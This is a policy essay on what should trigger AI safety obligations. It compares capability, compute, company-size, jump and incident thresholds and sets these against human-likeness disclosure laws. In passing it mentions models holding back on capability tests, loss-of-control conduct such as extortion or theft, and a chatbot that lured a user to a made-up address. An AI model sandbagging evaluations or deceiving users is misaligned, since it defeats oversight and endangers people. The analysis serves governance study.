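Several capability thresholds still compare AI systems with people. Anthropic's research threshold refers to replacing its research scientists and engineers. Its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons covers systems that can substitute for one of the world's leading specialists, a group of perhaps a few hundred people. A critic could fairly ask whether the companies, having rejected human likeness as a trigger, are still using it under another name.

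Dangerous-capability thresholds compare AI systems with people by the work they can do, not by how closely they resemble people. A system that designed a weapon in an afternoon, using methods no human chemist would recognize, would meet Anthropic's threshold, while one that could only pass for a chemist in conversation would not. Human ability is still a useful benchmark because a shortage of skilled people currently prevents many of these harms. Anthropic describes scarce expertise as the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind, so a system that could replace the experts would remove that barrier.

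One difficulty with the comparison is that the human baseline moves. A team of chemists can do more with an AI assistant than without one, so each new model would seem to add less than the last if evaluators compared it with whatever people can do today. Anthropic deals with this by fixing the baseline, for example as a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

The other difficulty is that replacing the whole research staff would, on its own, be a very late trigger, for the same reason that the undetected colleague was. Anthropic's second condition, a doubling in the rate of AI progress, avoids this problem because it applies however the work is divided between people and machines.

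*People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on November 30, 2026, proposes a much broader comparison with people. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to them. According to Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, these would be "evolving limits" measured by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Downes thinks this amounts to no limits, and he has a point, since a limit that evolves along with the models may never stop one. The proposal's second principle is closer to existing policy. It would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they go beyond each successive capability threshold.

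### When nobody can tell whether a model has crossed

A threshold is of little use if people can't tell when a model has reached it. Anthropic has had this trouble with its AI research threshold in particular. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Its Risk Report that month rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* argues that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

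Rewording the threshold has helped only a little. In July, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI made research dramatically faster while other sources of progress ran out, because the overall pace might then stay level instead of accelerating. That is a defensible reading of a threshold intended to detect the start of runaway improvement, but not many readers of the earlier versions would have guessed it. Anthropic added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

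In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration of AI research at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the company hadn't crossed the threshold by mid-July. On a strict reading, different duties apply on either side of the threshold, even though no danger appears between 1.97 and 2 and nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely.

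On November 10, a day after tentatively deciding that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company is heading. The policy allows for this because it counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

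Triggering on an expectation is a strength because a trigger that depends on benchmark scores will be late. The scores arrive after the research that produced them, and Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier filing that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic doesn't identify the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expects from them, and its redactions kept METR from sharing forecasts of this sort, among other material.

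It is also unclear what the announcement obliges Anthropic to do. Under the policy, Anthropic plans at this threshold to keep comprehensive logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by staff and models, among other measures. The policy also requires outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the research threshold. If Anthropic has crossed the threshold only through models it hasn't built yet, on a literal reading no existing model is highly capable and the review requirement hasn't taken effect. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

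The best way to handle this kind of ambiguity is to decide beforehand who bears the burden of proof. OpenAI began its precautions with Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level, more than three weeks before it was confident that Astra had reached it. Anthropic did something similar on a smaller scale when it promised a report on sabotage risk for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Both approaches will produce false alarms. These hardly matter when the precaution is as easy as writing a report, and a developer can introduce a more demanding precaution in several steps. Anthropic's policy suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties.

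### Is OpenAI's research threshold too late?

One objection to OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is that it would be met only long after the danger had begun. One way to meet it is for AI to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling of the pace. The two companies measure progress differently, but a tripling would meet Anthropic's threshold and not this part of OpenAI's.

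Requiring the speed-up to last several months makes the problem worse. If "several" means four, then by the time the trigger fired, developers would have made as much progress in those four months as they would have made in 20 at the old rate. Work on any precaution that takes a year to build would have needed to start well before then. This is a serious fault because the danger is that faster progress leaves less time to prepare.

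OpenAI could reply in two ways. First, a system can also meet the Critical threshold by outperforming human research scientists. OpenAI intends this condition as the leading indicator, and a system could meet it before any acceleration is measured. Second, the High level requires only that a model be as useful to each researcher as a capable mid-career engineering assistant, which is plainly early enough. But the duty to have safeguards during development applies only at Critical, so the High level doesn't bring the stricter precautions forward. An intermediate level, set at perhaps a doubling of the pace of research, would fix most of this problem.

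A threshold for single models may also be the wrong way to address a danger that comes from the overall pace of research. Anthropic seems to have reached this view. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans a separate framework on how quickly AI development should proceed, alongside its rules on dangerous models.

### Promises a company can rewrite

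Even a perfect threshold has no effect if the company ignores it or changes what crossing it requires. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the more demanding safeguards are in the industry-wide list, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

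Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops and the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said that one-sided commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic kept some conditional promises. It will delay development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That delay would last until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will also delay if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and its own fall short.

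In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz objected that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky, who had described the general form of if-then commitments in 2024 and now works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said that it might drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. That is accurate, but it supports most of the critics' case, because a commitment that lapses when competitors don't share it offers little protection in a race, when people most need it.

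Events in August 2026 cast some doubt on the idea that no company can slow down alone. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest run on hold for longer. Anthropic did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its guardrails already prevented the kind of misaligned behavior that might require such a pause. OpenAI still released one of the most capable models in the world two weeks later. However, a partial pause of a few weeks is a much smaller step than stopping until a hard safety problem is solved, and Axios noted that neither company was stopping.

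These are faults of voluntary promises, and changing the trigger would not fix them. It is now just as doubtful whether OpenAI's pledge to assist a rival close to AGI still holds, and an imitation threshold in a company policy would be equally easy to rewrite.

The Financial Times reported that in July 2026, the month of the break-in, OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily tell how much any change to the team affected the tests on which the thresholds depend.

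Anthropic's clearest failure came after a threshold had led it to apply the right safeguard to the right danger, when nobody checked that the safeguard was switched on everywhere. The company had been applying its stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers, on the assumption that its models might be able to help a novice. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, describes a gap in those classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months before the company disclosed it in August 2026. According to The Next Web's headline on the same risk report, 133 million contractor chats took place with the bioweapon filters off.

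## Matching the trigger to the duty

Capability thresholds are hard to apply partly because nobody can safely observe the harm they guard against. Some duties don't have this problem. When a customer mistakes a machine for a person, the false belief is itself the harm, or at least the means of causing it. A rule against that harm can depend on whether people would make that mistake, so it uses human likeness directly rather than as a proxy for something else.

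Several faults of the imitation test stop mattering when the duty it triggers is to tell users they are dealing with an AI. A regulator can test the product as shipped, without searching for the most convincing persona anyone could write, because the shipped product is the one that might mislead people. A developer can still avoid the duty by building an assistant that readily admits to being an AI, but that achieves the rule's purpose. Lead time matters little because a notice is quick to add.

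### The legal tests

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. Under its first paragraph, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people must design them to inform people that they are interacting with AI, unless this is "obvious" to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", given the circumstances and context. Systems that the law authorizes for detecting or investigating crimes, such as an AI undercover agent, are exempt. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

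The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit the "obvious" exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience. The provider has to demonstrate that the exception applies, which is harder if the system has a humanlike voice or a profile picture of a person. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal doesn't. The provider can't rely on the exception if the system can be used by children, elderly people or others who may find the interaction less obvious. The duty therefore applies to most products open to the public, however machinelike they seem.

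The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires the operator of a companion chatbot to give a clear notice if a reasonable person "would be misled to believe that the person is interacting with a human". The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, and it excludes bots used only for customer service. In doubtful cases, a European provider must give the notice unless it can show that its chatbot is obviously a machine, while in California no notice is required unless someone shows that a reasonable person would be misled.

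An older Californian law depends on the user's intent. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it unlawful to use a bot online with intent "to mislead the other person about its artificial identity". The user must also intend to deceive the person about the message's content in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A user who discloses the bot isn't liable. The law can therefore cover a clumsy bot but not a perfectly humanlike one used only to keep its owner company. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have changed this law, but it stalled in committee in August 2025.

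None of these laws uses a Turing test. Each depends on the judgment of an ordinary person who has had no warning, or on somebody's intentions, whereas a Turing test judge knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine. Hardly any of Cicero's unsuspecting opponents seem to have noticed that it was a machine, though players who knew to look for it did. Even ELIZA fooled some judges who were trying to catch it. A disclosure rule that waited until judges couldn't reliably tell machine from person would start much too late, so the right trigger here is the lower one in the Californian law, which is whether the system is likely to mislead.

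### When a notice isn't enough

Sexton's *AI Passed the Turing Test. What Does That Mean?* (2025) describes the kind of harm these laws address. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old stroke survivor from New Jersey, became infatuated with a chatbot called "Big sis Billie" and died on his way to meet it at an address it had made up. Sexton calls humanlike AI a new category of regulatory concern but says the Turing test does not measure progress toward AGI. The two positions are consistent and, together, close to the right view of what the test is good for.

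Sexton adds that people become attached to chatbots even when the chatbots don't seem human, and a notice does little about that. California's newest chatbot law responds to this problem. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that legislators named it after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT, which doesn't pretend to be a person. The law, *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026), keeps the "reasonable person" test for adults, but from July 2027 it also imposes duties triggered by the user's age. Operators must periodically remind every child user that they are dealing with AI, take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human or conscious, and limit sessions to an hour by default.

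Other legislators have also moved away from human likeness as a trigger, probably because a label is so easy to add that an unnecessary one does little harm. Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026) lists a new law under which businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue must disclose their customer-service chatbots, whether or not anyone would mistake them for people. A law on advertisements still depends on likeness, requiring a disclosure when an ad prominently features an AI-generated performer who gives a realistic impression of being human.

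The AI researcher Toby Walsh took the universal approach in 2015 when he proposed a "Turing Red Flag law", named after the nineteenth-century British rule requiring someone to carry a red flag ahead of a motor vehicle. Walsh wanted designers to build every autonomous system so that it was unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and to have it identify itself at the start of any interaction. The rule would cover driverless cars as well as chatbots. It needs no imitation test, because it applies to all autonomous systems and aims to prevent the condition that would activate an imitation trigger. Its main drawback is that people stop noticing labels they see everywhere. The European Commission calls this "banner blindness" and recommends fitting disclosures to their context.

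The philosopher Daniel Dennett saw a much greater danger in humanlike AI. His 2023 essay in The Atlantic compared it to counterfeit money, argued that "counterfeit people" threatened the trust on which democracy depends, and called for laws against creating them or passing them on. If he was right, human likeness could itself lead to catastrophe, and premise 3 of the argument would have an important exception. But the precautions would still have to fit the harm. Dennett wanted strict liability and something like a watermark, and Article 50 now requires a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. These measures would not stop a terrorist from using a model to design a pathogen, and securing a model's weights would do little for public trust.

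### What Bengio wrote

Bengio is the best-known person to have described passing for human as a danger threshold. His April 2023 post *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* explained why he had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. He wrote that "we have passed a critical threshold" because machines could now hold a conversation and "pretend to be human beings".

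This looks like the view that the argument rejects, but Bengio's next sentence is about misuse "for political purposes at the expense of democracy", and he then turns to the concentration of power in a few people, companies or countries. Capability thresholds guard against other kinds of danger, and human likeness is plainly relevant to political misuse. He also discusses autonomous systems whose behavior departs from human goals, but he treats them as a longer-term risk and doesn't link them to the Turing test. He adds that it would be "technically wrong" to say that GPT-4 would become autonomous.

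The letter based its trigger on a comparison with an existing model, GPT-4, rather than on the Turing test. That is closer to a capability threshold than to an imitation test. Bengio believed that systems of GPT-4's level already passed the Turing test, so a pause triggered by passing would have covered GPT-4 itself. He says explicitly that the letter concerned only systems nobody had yet developed.

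Bengio's belief about GPT-4 also shows how uncertain such a threshold is in practice. No machine passed the standard three-party test until almost two years after the post. Whether he was wrong depends on which version of the test he meant, and the post doesn't specify one.

Bengio took machines' new fluency as a sign that AI was advancing faster than expected and that governments, which take years to pass laws, should hurry. That is a reasonable use of a surprising result. It is hard to find anyone who defends the stronger rule, under which precautions against catastrophe would wait until a machine passed for human. The promises and contracts that came closest, such as OpenAI's Charter and its agreement with Microsoft, depended on AGI, which they defined in terms of work or profits. The argument is therefore less against a proposed rule than against the assumption that AI becomes dangerous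 when it becomes like us, which is easy to hold without defending.

### Compute, size, jumps and incidents

The AI Act uses different triggers for different duties. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the European Commission was to start enforcing its rules for the most advanced general-purpose models on the day the disclosure duty took effect. Developers of those models must address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. The main trigger for this duty is the use of 10^25 operations in training, regardless of how a chatbot behaves.

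American laws set the compute threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any used for later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same figure and takes effect in January 2027. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls compute "the common initial metric" for deciding which models need further oversight.

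A fixed compute threshold becomes less protective over time. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the link between compute and capability changes as algorithms improve. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of research acceleration. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, which is below even the European threshold. Toh and Jain conclude that compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling". High compute is a reason to look closely at a model, but low compute doesn't show that the model is safe.

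SB 53 combines compute with company size. Its heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is easy to check and a fair guide to who can afford an audit, but it has little to do with danger. A well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale has no revenue, and Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from an open model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200 of computing. According to Technology Law, a 2026 amendment to a separate California law on labeling AI-generated content removed that law's size trigger, a threshold of a million monthly users.

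A *jump* trigger applies when a model is much more capable than the one before it. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The proposal is attractive because it covers use inside the company, which duties tied to release don't, and because nobody has to list the dangers in advance. A big enough jump is a reason to look for dangers nobody has thought of. SB 1119 contains a modest version of this trigger. It requires an operator to carry out a new risk assessment before releasing a chatbot whose functionality or performance has materially changed.

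A developer could avoid a jump trigger by taking smaller steps. Suppose a rule applies to any model with at least four times the effective compute of its predecessor. A developer that tripled the figure each time would reach an 81-fold increase after four models without setting off the trigger. Comparing each new model with the last one that was fully assessed would fix this, because the second tripling would count as a ninefold jump. Deciding what counts as "much stronger" would still be difficult, for the same reasons that Anthropic and METR have struggled to measure a doubling in the pace of research.

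Incidents can also trigger safety obligations. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and OpenAI's governance framework describes how the company looks for them through automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators and the press. The framework also defines loss of control to include autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This definition compares what the system did with what a person might do, so it applies whether or not the system seems human.

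An incident shows what a system does when nobody has set up a test for that behavior, so it is some of the best evidence of propensity. A duty triggered by an incident comes too late to prevent it, but may come early enough to prevent something worse, as with the break-in at Hugging Face. Such a trigger also gives developers a reason not to look very hard for incidents. SB 1119 partly addresses this by requiring operators that admit children to accept incident reports from outsiders. The same requirement would suit frontier developers.

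### The triggers compared

The ratings below are judgments about duties that guard against catastrophic and alignment risk. The first row would rate much better for a disclosure duty.

| Trigger | Tracks the harm | Fires early enough | Measurable | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishability | Poorly | Only by luck | Partly: cheap to test, but prompts and judges change the result | No: an assistant that admits to being an AI never sets it off |
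| Capability threshold | Well | Partly: a buffer helps, but a model can cross during training | Partly: slow, and unclear near the threshold | Partly: a model may hold back |
| Training compute | Weakly | Yes: before training starts | Yes | Partly: developers can get more from less compute |
| Company size | Very weakly | Only by luck | Yes | Mostly |
| Jump over the previous model | Partly | Yes, if the developer measures it before using the model | Partly: no agreed unit | Partly: small steps avoid it, unless the rule adds them up |
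| Incident | Well, for harms like the one observed | Only for later or larger harms | Partly: somebody has to notice | No: a developer can avoid looking |

The hardest choice is between capability thresholds and compute thresholds. Compute does at least as well on three of the four criteria, but tracking the harm matters most, and a compute threshold can't distinguish a model that helps with weapons from an equally large one that doesn't. Capability thresholds are therefore better for deciding on expensive safeguards, even though companies have had trouble with them, while compute is better for deciding whom to test.

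Company size and indistinguishability are both weak indicators of danger, but I'd still put size ahead. Training a frontier model is expensive, so a company's revenue is somewhat related to whether it has one, and a regulator can look up revenue quickly. Half a billion dollars of revenue is also harder to change than the result of an imitation test, which a developer could alter overnight by rewriting a prompt.

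The rating for jumps could reasonably be lower. A model can improve a lot at mathematics without becoming more dangerous, while a small improvement can get a novice past the last difficult step in making a weapon. A jump is best seen as a measure of how out of date the previous safety assessment is. It is therefore a good trigger for repeating the assessment, with a short wait while evaluators do so, but a weak trigger for permanent duties.

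### From a cheap trigger to a costlier test

These triggers work best in sequence, as in Heim and Koessler's scheme, which can save a lot of testing. If a thorough test of one model takes a specialist team a month, and a compute threshold picks out 20 models from 100, testing takes 20 team-months instead of 100. OpenAI uses a similar sequence in its own testing. It starts with evaluations it can run on every model. Some of these can help rule out that a model has reached a new risk tier, but they can't establish that it has. OpenAI then uses evidence that takes more work, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model and third-party evaluations.

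In such a sequence, later stages can correct false alarms but not misses. If the first stage catches a share *a* of the dangerous models and the second catches a share *b* of those that reach it, together they catch

*a* × *b*.

A compute filter that catches 95% of dangerous systems, followed by tests that catch 90% of those, catches about 86% overall. The hypothetical trigger from the start of the argument caught one in four. With that as the filter, the same tests would catch 22.5% overall, and even perfect tests could catch no more than 25%. The first stage should therefore accept many false alarms in order to miss very few dangerous systems. An imitation test is worst at this, because a specialized biology model or a hacking program would fail it and never reach the tests that might have revealed what it could do.

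### Human likeness as one signal among several

A defender of the imitation test could accept all this and propose using the test as one of several alarms rather than as a gate. Any alarm would lead to closer testing, so failing the imitation test would never by itself exempt a model from it. Toh and Jain use this kind of rule to sort AI systems into tiers of access. A system goes into the highest tier that any measure indicates, so describing a powerful model as educational can't move it down.

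This arrangement removes the worst fault of the imitation test, but every added signal brings its own false alarms. If errors are independent, two signals that each catch 80% of dangerous models and go off for 10% of harmless ones will together miss 4% of the dangerous models and raise false alarms for 19% of the harmless ones. Adding the invented imitation test, which caught a quarter of the dangerous systems and went off for half of the others, lowers misses from 4% to 3% but raises false alarms from 19% to about 60%. A stricter imitation test would raise fewer false alarms, but it would also catch fewer of the dangerous models that the other signals miss.

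The real figures could be more favorable than these. That depends largely on whether an imitation test catches models that other tests miss, and there is little reason to expect this for weapons or hacking. For a broad measure that might detect unlisted dangers, a general capability index works as well and depends less on a persona. Most leading models now pass the imitation test, so a pass can't help a regulator decide which of them to test next.

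An imitation test could still be useful where the danger comes from impersonation. A system that can keep up a false identity for hours, or imitate a particular person well enough to fool that person's friends, is more useful to a fraudster and better able to talk its way past a human gatekeeper. Existing tests for weapons knowledge or hacking wouldn't reveal this ability. Passing an imitation test of either kind would be a good reason to test whether the system can defeat identity checks or run long scams, and to watch for both uses after release. OpenAI considers monitoring after release better suited than advance testing to many manipulation risks. An imitation test could at least help a company decide which products to monitor most closely.
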